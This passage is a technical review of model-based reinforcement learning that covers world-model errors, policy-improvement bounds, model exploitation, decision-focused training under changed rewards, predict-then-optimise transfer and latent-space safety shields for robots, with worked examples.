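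Guei and colleagues also varied how many simulations the search could run. More simulations led to stronger play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the number reached the thousands, possibly because errors accumulated. Large searches can still work with an inaccurate model because MuZero averages many value estimates. In Go, overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled, so the averages were more accurate than single estimates. However, the researchers measured this along games the agent had played. Errors on unfamiliar moves may not cancel as well, and a search that picks the highest value will tend to pick overestimates.

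A change of policy can also be built into an agent. TD-MPC2 collects data with a planner, which chooses the real actions, but it learns the value of a different policy, a network that suggests actions to the planner. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that the learned values were far too high on some tasks. They calculated the true values by running the policy network for 100 episodes. The error was 15% on a simulated hopper with 4 action dimensions, 231% on a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% on a running humanoid with 61.

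An agent that overestimates an action will normally try it and discover the mistake, but TD-MPC2's planner can prevent this. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small world that has two end states, one of which the agent overvalues. When the agent starts on the left, the planner looks one step ahead, correctly takes the better route for a reward of 10, and never visits the overvalued state. The error remains, so when the agent starts on the right, it goes to the wrong end state. The error is in the value function, not the model's dynamics, but the planner uses both, adding the learned value at the end of each imagined trajectory.

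Their remedy is to penalise the policy network for choosing actions that are unlikely given the planner's choices stored in the data. The penalty takes fewer than ten lines of code, and they report large improvements, especially on the 61-dimensional humanoid tasks. The robot controller in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) still includes it.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) changed the planner instead. Their planner starts from five action sequences proposed by the policy network, adjusts each one slightly, and penalizes disagreement among several value estimates. It takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's usual planner. They report that it can outperform the usual planner across 24 control tasks, but their experiments change several things at once, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from staying near the policy.

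These fixes keep the agent near the data because the model and value function are only reliable there. That works well for improving one agent, but it doesn't help an owner evaluate a very different policy.

### Guarantees for nearby policies

Recent theory gives a reason for staying close. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, studied when an improvement in a learned model guarantees an improvement in reality. They measure the distance between two policies by the ratio of their action probabilities. If the old policy takes an action 10% of the time and the new one takes it 11% of the time, the ratio is 1.1. Let *D* be the largest such ratio over all states and actions. For a new policy π̄ that is close enough to the behaviour policy, they prove that

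$$\left|J_M(\bar\pi) - J_{\hat M}(\bar\pi)\right| \;\le\; L\cdot\frac{\ell_R/\gamma + K\,\ell_P}{1/D-\gamma}$$

where ℓ_R and ℓ_P are the average errors in the model's reward and next latent state on the behaviour policy's data, *L* is the average episode length, and *K* measures how sharply values can change between nearby latent states. Unlike a worst-case bound over the whole state space, this one uses errors that a developer can estimate from the data.

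The bound applies only when the two policies are very close, because it requires *D* to be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, if the behaviour policy takes an action 10% of the time, the new policy can take it at most about 10.1% of the time. The bound multiplies the errors by 100 at *D* = 1 and by about 199 at *D* = 1.005, and the factor goes to infinity as *D* approaches 1/γ. The new policy must also use exactly the same set of actions as the old one in every state, so if the behaviour policy is deterministic, no other policy qualifies.

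To see why a large policy step is dangerous, suppose an agent reaches state A 90% of the time and state B 10% of the time. Its current policy nearly always takes the same action in both, and both are worth about the same, so its encoder merges them into one latent state. Through rare exploration, almost all of it in A, the agent finds that another action gives a reward of +2. If it switches to that action everywhere, it gets −20 in B, and its average reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−20) = −0.2, which is worse than before. The merge was harmless under the old policy, so a loss based on that policy's values did not train the encoder to separate A from B. The data also contained almost no examples of the new action in B.

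Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze with this structure and trained two agents on it from pixels. The first used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits the size of each policy update but has no world model. This agent merged the two states and got a return of about 4.8. The second used their algorithm, DeepSPI, which adds the reward and transition losses to PPO's limited updates. It kept the states apart and got a return of about 8. DeepSPI also performed better than PPO overall on 57 Atari games.

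This is useful evidence that prediction losses can preserve distinctions that the current policy doesn't need. But the evidence comes from PPO, not MuZero, and the bound assumes reward and latent-transition losses, which MuZero's loss doesn't include in full. DeepSPI also discourages large policy changes without forbidding them, so the guarantee doesn't apply exactly to the algorithm. A policy trained entirely on trajectories imagined by the model learned in several games, but its overall median score was below the baselines.

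### Model exploitation

Model exploitation has so far meant that a planner finds a policy that looks better in the model than it is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition. Two transition models, T (here, reality) and T̂ (the learned model), are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

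A model is exploitable if it gets the order of even one pair of policies wrong, regardless of the size of its errors. A model whose returns are all half the real ones isn't exploitable, because the order stays the same, but a very accurate model can be if two policies are nearly tied. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the ranking of two actions, so they accept a new policy only if the policy's predicted gain exceeds a bound on the model's error.

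Under the main theorem, exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the same reward function in the model and in reality. It excludes *trivial* models, in which every policy has the same return, and *equivalent* models, which rank all policies exactly as reality does. Every other model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a set that includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities.

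The proof treats the return as a function of the policy's action probabilities. By the Bellman equation, this function is a ratio of two polynomials, so it is smooth and has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest. Reality and the model each have their own gradient. If the two gradients point in different directions anywhere in the open set, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the two returns rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open set, they must do so for every policy, because both returns are ratios of polynomials, and the model must be equivalent to reality.

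For example, suppose the delivery robot's policy includes the probability *p* of taking the lift and the probability *q* of recharging at the dock. Near the current policy, the real return rises by 1 per unit of *p* and doesn't depend on *q*. The model predicts the effect of *p* correctly but wrongly adds 0.1 per unit of *q*. If we lower *p* by 0.005 and raise *q* by 0.1, the real return falls by 0.005, while the model's predicted return rises by 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. A small error in the effect of one parameter is enough to make the model rank the two policies in the wrong order, but their real returns differ by only 0.005.

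The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has no general result for a finite list of policies, and it leaves open what would guarantee that a useful, unexploitable model exists in that case. An owner choosing between two specific policies therefore can't conclude from the theorem that the model will rank them wrongly.

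These results hold for any training loss. A likelihood-trained model with small errors is exploitable, and so is a decision-aware one, unless it ranks every policy correctly. A model that is proper value equivalent for all policies, including stochastic ones, is not exploitable, even if its transitions are badly wrong. An exploitable model isn't necessarily harmful, since one that is right only about deterministic policies still leads a planner to the best policy.

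### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are unavoidable, the paper also asks when large ones can be ruled out. A pair of models is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies where reality prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write *h* = 1/(1 − γ) for the effective horizon, which is also the largest possible return. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions for any state and action. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.) A known result, the simulation lemma in its tight form, says that the model's return for any policy differs from the real return by at most

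$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

For a reversal larger than ε on both sides, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most *B*, so this is impossible if *B* ≤ ε. Solving *B* = ε for *h* gives the *safe horizon*:

$$H=\tfrac12\left(1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}}\,\right)$$

If the effective horizon is no longer than *H*, the model reverses no pair of policies by more than ε. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, *H* is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, or γ ≈ 0.91. At a common setting such as γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and the same model could reverse policies by almost 50 out of a maximum return of 100. To guarantee ε = 1 at that horizon, δ would have to be about 0.0001. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ).

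No tighter general bound in these quantities is possible, because the following example reaches it. In one state, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step and has two actions. The safe action keeps it there, and the risky action has a probability δ of sending it permanently to a state with no reward. The model has the two actions swapped. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, always choosing the safe action has a value of 11 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 10, but the model reverses these values.

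Reversals can be much smaller than the bound in less contrived models. The paper compares the largest reversal with the bound in small three-state examples with γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. One exploitable model with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while the bound was 8.79. Another with δ = 0.64 had a reversal of 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. A model with δ = 0.14 ranked the policies correctly, although the bound was 5.58. These few examples don't show how large reversals usually are in practice.

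The assumptions also make the safe horizon hard to use for the models in this section. Calculating it requires the largest error over all states and actions, including those the behaviour policy never tried, so a low average error on the training data isn't enough. MuZero's model predicts latent states rather than a distribution over real next states, so δ can't be calculated for it directly. The post-room model of the lift predicts real states, but its predictions are always wrong, so δ = 1 and its safe horizon is 1 + ε, barely more than a single step.

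## What happens when the task or reward changes?

The theorems on model exploitation assume that the model and reality share one reward function. Changing the reward does not change how the environment behaves, so the owner of a perfect model can find the best new policy by planning again with the new reward, without retraining the model. A decision-focused model may not allow this, because many different models can produce the best plan for the old reward. The training objective gives them all the same score, including those that fail badly on the new reward.

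### Many models, one score

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, write the decision-focused objective as

$$\theta_{\mathrm{DF}} \in \arg\max_\theta\; J_{T_*,R}\bigl(\pi^*(\theta,R)\bigr)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, π*(θ,R) is the model's best policy for reward *R*, and *J* is that policy's return under the real transitions T\*. The parameters affect the score only through the policy. Value equivalence constrains the model more, because it fixes the results of some Bellman updates. The span result, which identifies harmless new rewards for a value-equivalent model, relies on those exact updates, so it doesn't apply here.

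Suppose the delivery robot can take the lift, which is worth 5, or the ramp, which is worth 3. One model predicts these values, and another predicts 50 and −10. Both send the robot to the lift, so both earn the same real return. The owner then adds a bonus of 4 for using the ramp, to keep the lift free for visitors. The ramp is now worth 7, and the first model sends the robot there. The second model's prediction for the ramp, with the bonus, is only −6, so it still sends the robot to the lift.

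As long as the reward stays the same, this freedom is an advantage, as Grimm and colleagues noted, because a larger set of solutions makes it easier to find one. But when Sharma and colleagues trained several decision-focused models of a cancer simulator on one reward, the models gave very different returns on other rewards.

### Two kinds of slip, one parameter

Their simplest test, 2D-World, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent starts at (0, 0) and moves along one of two axes at each step. The floor is slippery, so each step carries it 1.5 along the first axis or 5 along the second. The episode ends when either coordinate crosses 25. The first reward is 5 per step while the first coordinate is at most 2.5, and −1 beyond that. The second reward grows with the square of the second coordinate up to 13, then drops to −201.

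The model has a single slip parameter for two axes whose true slips are 1.5 and 5, so it can't match both. Sharma and colleagues trained the decision-focused model on the first reward alone, and it learned a value close to 1.5. Any value between 1.5 and 2.5 correctly predicts that one step along the first axis stays in the rewarded strip and a second step leaves it, so the first reward hardly distinguishes between them. If the data come from a policy that picks both axes equally often, likelihood training settles on the average, (1.5 + 5)/2 = 3.25. If the policy picked the first axis nine times in ten, the result would be 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.85. When a model is too small for its environment, the result of likelihood training therefore also depends on the policy that collected the data.

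Now suppose the first reward has a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2. For three steps along the second axis, the decision-focused model predicts a position of 4.5 and a reward of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 22.8 = 8.6 at the last step. The real position is 15, which is over the cliff, and the real reward is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 201 = −36.2. Replanning at every step doesn't help, because after two steps the agent observes that it is at 10, but the model predicts the next step will take it only to 11.5.

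From the same position, the likelihood-trained model predicts 13.25, just past the cliff, so an exact planner would stop in time. This fits the test results, in which the likelihood-trained model transferred better than the decision-focused one. But the margin is small, and if the cliff were at 13.5, planning with the same model would send the agent over it.

The errors come from the loss and the model's limited capacity. Coverage doesn't explain them, because the true simulator was available throughout training. With a separate parameter for each axis, likelihood training would recover 1.5 and 5 exactly, but decision-focused training on the first reward would still provide little signal for correcting the second parameter.

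### Training for a range of rewards

Sharma and colleagues use the freedom in the decision-focused objective to choose a better model. They assume that every reward the owner might want is a weighted mix of known components, R_w = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, with weights that sum to 1. In cancer treatment, one component might reward shrinking the tumour and another might penalise side effects. The developer has to give the range of plausible weights but not how likely each one is. Training then seeks the model with the best average return over that range, provided that its return on the original reward, with weights w̄, stays above a floor δ:

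$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(w)}\bigl[J_{T_*,R_w}(\theta)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{T_*,R_{\bar w}}(\theta)\ge\delta$$

To make this easier to optimise, they replace the constraint with an added term, λ(J(θ) − δ), where *J* is the return on the original reward. With λ = 0, only the average matters. As λ grows without limit, the objective approaches the ordinary decision-focused one.

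The algorithm first spreads a grid of weights evenly over the range. For each set of weights, it plans in the current model, runs the resulting policy in the true environment and records the return. It then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average return, and repeats the cycle until the values settle.

The adjustment requires knowing how the best policy in the model shifts when a parameter changes. At the best policy, the slope of the model's predicted return is zero. If θ changes slightly, the policy must move just enough to keep the slope at zero, which gives

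$$\frac{d\pi^*}{d\theta} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 J_{T_\theta,R}}{\partial\pi^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J_{T_\theta,R}}{\partial\pi\,\partial\theta}$$

This technique is called implicit differentiation. Suppose the policy is a single number π, the model predicts a return of −(π − θ)², and the real return is −(π − 3)². The best policy in the model is π = θ, and the formula gives −(−2)⁻¹ × 2 = 1, so the policy changes by the same amount as θ. At θ = 1, the real return rises by 4 per unit of π, and therefore by 4 per unit of θ, so training raises θ towards 3.

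For every weight on the first reward between 0.8 and 1, the robust model in 2D-World came close to the best return possible with one parameter, and it lost almost nothing on the original reward. "Robust" is a weaker claim than it may sound, because the objective averages over the range, so a model that does very well on most of it can still score best despite doing badly at one end. The method sets a minimum return only for the original reward.

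The method also needs a new plan for every point on the grid at every update. With weights in steps of 0.1, two reward components need 11 plans, three need 66 and four need 286. Sharma and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using simple models. With linear dynamics, a standard planner found the best policy for their cancer simulator in under a second, whereas training a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns action values, takes hours.

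### What the theorem proves

They also give a theorem that seems to show that the robust model is safer on new rewards. It bounds the gap between the true optimal action values and the optimal action values in the model. On a new reward *w*, the bounds are

$$\text{decision-focused: }\;\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\;\frac{\epsilon_w}{1-\gamma}$$

where r_max is the largest possible reward and ε_w is the largest error that the robust model makes in a single Bellman update for that reward. The theorem calls the robust bound tighter because training reduces ε_w, while the decision-focused bound is a constant.

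The proof of the first bound uses only the fact that two probability distributions can't differ by more than a fixed amount. The bound therefore holds for any model, including the robust model and one that picks the next state at random. In the environment that tested the theorem, rewards are at most 40 and γ = 0.9, so the bound is 0.9 × 40 / 0.01 = 3,600. But action values there can't exceed 40/0.1 = 400, so the gap can't either. Whenever γ is above 0.5, the bound is larger than the largest possible gap, so it gives no information about how a decision-focused model will perform.

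The robust bound doesn't depend on robust training either. The same formula applies to a decision-focused model if its ε_w is measured on the new reward. The theorem compares a measured error with a worst case.

The experiment accompanying the theorem is better evidence. In a random environment with 20 states and two actions, Sharma and colleagues trained both models with a weight of 0.2 on the first reward component. When that weight was raised above 0.8, the upper bound on the robust model's gap was lower than the decision-focused model's actual gap, so the robust model's values must have been more accurate. The result covers only one small environment, and it doesn't show that the robust model chose better actions, because a model with inaccurate values can still choose the right ones.

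### A cancer simulator and intensive-care records

The cancer simulator models how a slow-growing brain tumour responds to the drug temozolomide. The state is made up of three kinds of tumour tissue, the drug concentration and the time, and the only decision is whether to give a dose. Sharma and colleagues fitted linear models, which can't represent the simulator's equations. They trained with a reward that put a weight of 0.75 on shrinking the tumour and 0.25 on keeping the drug level low, then tested weights on shrinkage from 0.5 to 1. The table gives each model's typical (root mean squared) error in predicting the next state, and one of its learned coefficients.

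| Quantity | Likelihood-trained | Decision-focused | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Error: proliferating tissue | 0.873 | 3.476 | 2.358 |
| Error: quiescent tissue | 6.804 | 7.527 | 7.412 |
| Error: damaged tissue | 5.193 | 5.917 | 5.298 |
| Learned effect of time on concentration | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.13 |

The likelihood-trained model predicted all four quantities best, but the policies planned with it were poor. The robust model's error on drug concentration was 12 times as large, yet its policies earned higher returns than those of the other two models across the range of rewards. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, the robust model's policies shrank the tumour by about 35%, compared with 20% for the decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate many doses, both models' policies shrank it by about 50%.

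The last row of the table helps to explain this. The robust model overestimates the drug concentration late in treatment, so its plans hold back doses when the reward penalises the drug. The decision-focused model has the opposite bias and doses more aggressively. The robust model's error happens to be useful here, but a doctor who wanted to predict tomorrow's drug concentration would do better to use the likelihood-trained model. Sharma and colleagues present the readability of simple models as a benefit, but a clinician who read the robust model's coefficients could wrongly conclude that the concentration rises during treatment simply because time passes.

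The second medical test used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The model is a table of transition probabilities between 24 states, which combine coarse levels of blood pressure, oxygen, consciousness and kidney function. Each action sets whether to give fluids and whether to give a drug that raises blood pressure. Training rewarded only good blood pressure and kidney function, and the tests shifted weight towards oxygen and consciousness. The decision-focused model's returns dropped sharply when the reward changed. The likelihood-trained model was less sensitive, but its returns were low throughout. The robust model did best on both the original and the changed rewards.

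No patient was treated under any of these policies, so researchers have to estimate each policy's return from recorded data, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. This works badly for policies that depart far from what clinicians did. If a policy always picks an action that clinicians chose 20% of the time, only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of the recorded stays still match it after five steps, which is less than one of the 2,439 stays in the test set. Sharma and colleagues limited the problem by forbidding actions with a probability below 3% in the training data. This guards against coverage errors, but the test then provides little evidence about policies that differ much from current practice.

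Three conditions limit how far these results extend. The models were deliberately too small for their environments, and a larger likelihood-trained model might have closed much of the gap. In the simulated tests, training had unlimited access to the true environment, so the tests did not examine the effects of limited data coverage. Every test reward was also a new mix of components known in advance, and the robust objective does not account for a component outside that set, such as a new concern about a different side effect.

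### Forecasts that feed a single decision

*Predict-then-optimise* problems offer a cleaner test. A model predicts costs or values, and a solver uses them to make one decision, such as choosing the cheapest route or the best set of items to pack. There are no sequences of states, so the predicted costs take the place of the world model. Decision-focused training minimises *regret*, the extra cost of deciding from predicted costs instead of true ones. The usual alternative minimises squared prediction error, which amounts to likelihood training with Gaussian noise. In this literature, a "constraint" is any limit on the allowed decisions, such as a budget, and need not concern harm.

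The same non-uniqueness appears with a single number. Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning*, consider a decision between −½ and ½ whose cost per unit lies somewhere between 1 and 2. The best choice is always −½. They use a standard decision-focused loss called SPO+, which here equals

$$\tfrac12\,|c-2\hat c|-\hat c+\tfrac{c}{2}$$

for a true cost *c* and a prediction ĉ. If ĉ is 1 or more, then 2ĉ is at least as large as *c*, and the terms cancel to zero. A prediction of 1,000 therefore scores as well as the true average, 1.5. Now suppose the owner receives a subsidy of 3 per unit. The average cost becomes −1.5, so the best choice is ½. A model that predicts 1.5 gets this right, while one that predicts 10 expects a net cost of 7, chooses −½, and loses 1.5 on average.

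Xu and colleagues also prove that, if costs are spread symmetrically around their average, SPO+ has a single best prediction exactly when every possible shift in the costs would sometimes make the old decision wrong. They ignore differences that can't affect any decision, such as adding the same amount to every route of equal length. In the example, adding any amount to a cost between 1 and 2 leaves −½ as the best choice, so nothing rules out predictions that are too high. If the data also included costs well below zero, some of them would change sign under a shift, and the loss would rule out the high predictions too. More varied data can therefore fix this fault if it includes cases where the best decision changes. Xu and colleagues prove this for unlimited data and don't guarantee transfer in practice.

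*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) shows which errors a decision-focused loss ignores when the decision is subject to limits. Under standard regularity conditions, the gradient of regret is the prediction error minus the part that only pushes against limits already reached. Suppose a portfolio may not hold negative amounts of any share, and the best portfolio contains none of share C. While that holds, an error in the forecast for C doesn't change the portfolio, and the training signal for it is zero. The model may therefore predict a loss of 2% or 20% for C without being corrected. If the owner later allows short selling, which is betting on a fall in price, that difference determines how much of C to sell short.

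They tested such changes directly on two problems. The first is to find the lowest-cost route between two corners of a 5 × 5 grid, and the change is to use the other two corners. The second is to choose from 100 items under a weight limit. They set the limit at half the items' total weight in training, then changed it. The table shows regret as a percentage of the best possible result, in the setting where a linear predictor fits the true costs worst. PEAR is their decision-focused method.

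| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route, as trained | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Route, other corners | 14.0 | 43.4 | 21.4 |
| Packing, 50% of weight (as trained) | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Packing, 30% | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Packing, 90% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

On the route problem, changing the corners that the route connects made both decision-focused methods much worse and moved squared error from last place to first. The decision-focused losses had done little to correct the predicted costs of edges that good routes in the original direction rarely used, even though the training data gave a cost for every edge of the grid. The squared-error model's regret of 14% is still poor, because the linear predictor has limited capacity. In the easiest setting, where a linear predictor fits well, the squared-error model had a regret of about 0.14% on both routes. SPO+ had slightly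 lower regret on the original route, at 0.12%, but much higher regret on the new one, at 9.4%.

The packing results are more favourable to decision-focused training. A tighter limit made the choice harder for every method, but most decision-focused methods kept their lead. With a limit of 90%, four of the five did worse than squared error. This is probably because the task becomes choosing which few items to leave out, and these are mostly items that the original task rejected anyway, so their exact values didn't matter in training. PEAR did best in all three packing settings in the table, although it predicted item values much less accurately than the squared-error model.

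The portfolio test used real share prices. PEAR had lower regret than squared error on the original task (85% against 91%), but once short selling was allowed, squared error had lower regret at every short-selling limit tested. With short positions of up to 10% in any share, regret was 120% for squared error and 124% for PEAR, so both fell short of perfect forecasts by more than the entire gain those forecasts would have made.

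Smaller changes can have no visible effect. When Xu and colleagues raised the cap on each industry in a portfolio from 10% to 12%, all their methods had almost identical regret, even though their prediction errors differed up to sevenfold. In a recommendation task, a linear SPO+ model outperformed a standard regression for lists of 5, 10 and 15 items despite its larger prediction errors. In an energy-storage task with altered prices, SPO+ had an advantage only under the largest price change, and that advantage was much smaller than the variation between training runs.

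Two other approaches avoid reusing a model trained for one objective. *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize* (2022) trains shared parameters on a weighted sum of the decision losses for several problems, much as the robust objective averages over rewards. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues let the model keep learning while the objective and the data change. They prove bounds on its regret over time, and their algorithms outperformed two standard methods on a packing problem. Online learning suits an owner who sees the result of each decision soon afterwards, but it doesn't help one who must get the first decision after a change right.

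### Models trained on many tasks

The larger decision-aware systems train on many tasks before adapting to new ones. *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes models with 1 million to 317 million parameters, trained on 80 simulated control tasks that differ in goals, robot bodies and action spaces. In a transfer test, a 19-million-parameter model was trained on 70 tasks and fine-tuned on the other 10. After 20,000 steps of new experience, it scored about twice as high as a model trained from scratch. The paper calls this result promising but exploratory, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists multi-task transfer as an open problem for such agents.

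Doubling the score of an agent trained from scratch after so few steps is a modest achievement. The test also doesn't show how the pretrained model would have done if only its planner's reward had changed, because the held-out tasks can involve new dynamics and the model learned from new data. Data coverage may also explain some of the gain. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) notes that the official multi-task version of TD-MPC2 learns from a fixed set of 545 million transitions, which is far more varied than the data one agent collects while learning one task.

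TD-MPC2's consistency loss doesn't depend on reward, but it only partly protects the model when the reward changes, because the target for each prediction comes from the model's own encoder. If the encoder leaves out whether a window is open, the target leaves it out too, so the consistency loss can be zero even though the model has no information about windows. Adding tasks helps because each new reward increases the loss if the encoder drops information that the reward depends on. Similarly, Letcher and colleagues' theorems show that several rewards can identify an environment that one reward cannot.

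However, training on many tasks may improve transfer even without planning in the model. Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2, plans with a single world model trained on hundreds of tasks described in words. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with MR.Q, an agent that also learns to predict latent states, rewards and when episodes end, but never uses those predictions to plan. MR.Q matched or beat Newt across several collections of tasks, which suggests that the predictions were useful mainly for training a good encoder.

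## What happens when a constraint or shield is added after training?

A good encoder matters even more when someone adds a safety rule after training, because a shield can only prevent dangers that the latent state encodes. Researchers usually build such shields on general models, which learn to predict images or image features without being trained for a particular decision. These shields can still fail, so avoiding decision-aware losses is not enough to prevent failure.

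### From camera images to a shield

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a method that later systems reuse. An encoder turns camera images into a latent state *z*, and a transition model predicts the next latent state for each action. The developer labels recorded images as safe or failed and uses them to train a classifier ℓ(*z*) that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. An owner can therefore state a rule by giving examples, which helps when the rule is hard to write down, such as "don't spill the sweets".

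The classifier alone reacts too late, because it recognises a spill only when the sweets are already on the table. The shield needs the larger set of states from which the robot will fail whatever it does. To find that set, the method solves

$$V(z)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

where *z′* is the next latent state after action *a*. The ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards, but this one keeps track of the worst moment. *V*(*z*) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will reach from *z* if it does its best to stay safe, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

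Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards a staircase, and ℓ is 1 on the landing and −1 on the stairs. At the edge it is moving too fast to stop, so every action leads to the stairs and *V* = min(1, −1) = −1, although it hasn't fallen yet. One step earlier it can still brake and reach a state where *V* = 1, so *V* = min(1, max(1, −1)) = 1, and the shield has to act then.

Latent states have too many dimensions to tabulate (544 in one experiment), so Nakamura and colleagues approximate *V* by reinforcement learning on trajectories that the world model generates. In their first test, each trajectory started from a recorded image and ran for only 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from the data. The training also produces a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest *V*. When a controller proposes an action, the shield predicts the next latent state. If *V* there is above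 a small threshold, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the safety policy's action. *V* is calculated without the controller, so one shield can serve a human operator and several learned policies.

### How well it works, and what the data must contain

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle. The world model learned by reconstructing camera images from 2,000 trajectories of random driving. The exact safe set is known for this problem, and the shield kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs that began where safety was possible. A version that used the car's true position kept it safe in 246.

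The next test was to pick up a block without toppling its two neighbours. The controller, a version of Dreamer called DreamerV3, knocked a neighbour over in 36% of 50 runs. The shield reduced this to 20% and never stopped the robot from finishing. In one sequence, the shield detected at step 14 that the blocks were going to fall, while the classifier detected the fall only at step 28, when they were down.

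The constraint wasn't really new to the model in these simulations, because Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model, and the reward in the block task already penalised knocking blocks over. Their hardware test, in which a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles, comes closer to adding a rule afterwards. They first trained the world model to predict the next frame's features as computed by DINOv2, a pretrained image network, and trained the classifier once that model was finished. A policy trained on unsafe demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the shield and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. But the researchers already had the rule in mind when they gathered data, since 150 of the 1,300 training trajectories were deliberate spills.

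Gaps in the data can make a shield too cautious or too permissive, depending on what is missing. When the car's training data contained no right turns, the shield was too cautious because it treated a collision as unavoidable whenever only a right turn could prevent it. With the sweets, the shield still worked when the bag was a different colour or the table had a black cloth, but it was too permissive with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer, and failed to prevent spills. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image features carried over to the new bags but that the transition model had too little data to predict how they would move.

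### Hazards that the camera doesn't show

A general model can learn only what its sensors record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests two hazards that an ordinary camera largely misses.

In one experiment, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A Dreamer model, which learns partly by reconstructing its observations, was trained on 180 recorded lifts. With ordinary images alone, the shield failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With infrared images as well, it lifted the pan every time. The problem with ordinary images alone is called an *estimation gap*, because the current observation doesn't reveal whether the constraint is being violated.

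The other experiment involved pouring from an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The camera image clearly shows a spill but not how much rice is left in the bottle, so the model can recognise a failure and still be unable to foresee it (a *prediction gap*). The world model here predicted future image features, and the shield checked 16 steps ahead. Over 50 pours from a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper did so only once.

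To detect estimation gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. They train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and estimate

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

where *Y* is the safe-or-unsafe label, *X* the observation and *H* the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the observation says nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the question. For the wax it was 0.22 with ordinary images and 0.80 with infrared. Plain accuracy makes the two look much closer, at 87% and 97%.

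For the rice, the ratio was 0.96 with ordinary images, because a spill is easy to see once it has happened. This measure therefore can't reveal a prediction gap, so a second test rolls the model forward 16 steps without new observations and compares its predicted labels with the real ones. The camera-only wax model was right in 83% of cases, but always predicting "safe" would have been right in about 90%. Most of its errors were false alarms. In one example it predicted that the wax would still overheat if the pan were lifted, and a shield using such predictions would have little basis for choosing to lift it.

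These errors are hard to attribute to either the training loss or the data's coverage. The robot's data included plenty of hot wax, so the relevant states were covered, but the camera images carried little information about temperature. Training on the same images with a different loss could not have added that information. The problem is best seen as a coverage gap caused by a missing sensor instead of missing states.

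For the wax, Kim and colleagues changed both the data and the loss. Their new model took only ordinary images as input, but during training it also had to reconstruct the infrared images. The resulting shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The encoder's output still contained little information about the current temperature (the ratio was 0.15), so the shield had learned how to respond without learning when to do it. It lifted the pan earlier than the infrared version did, and at much more variable temperatures.

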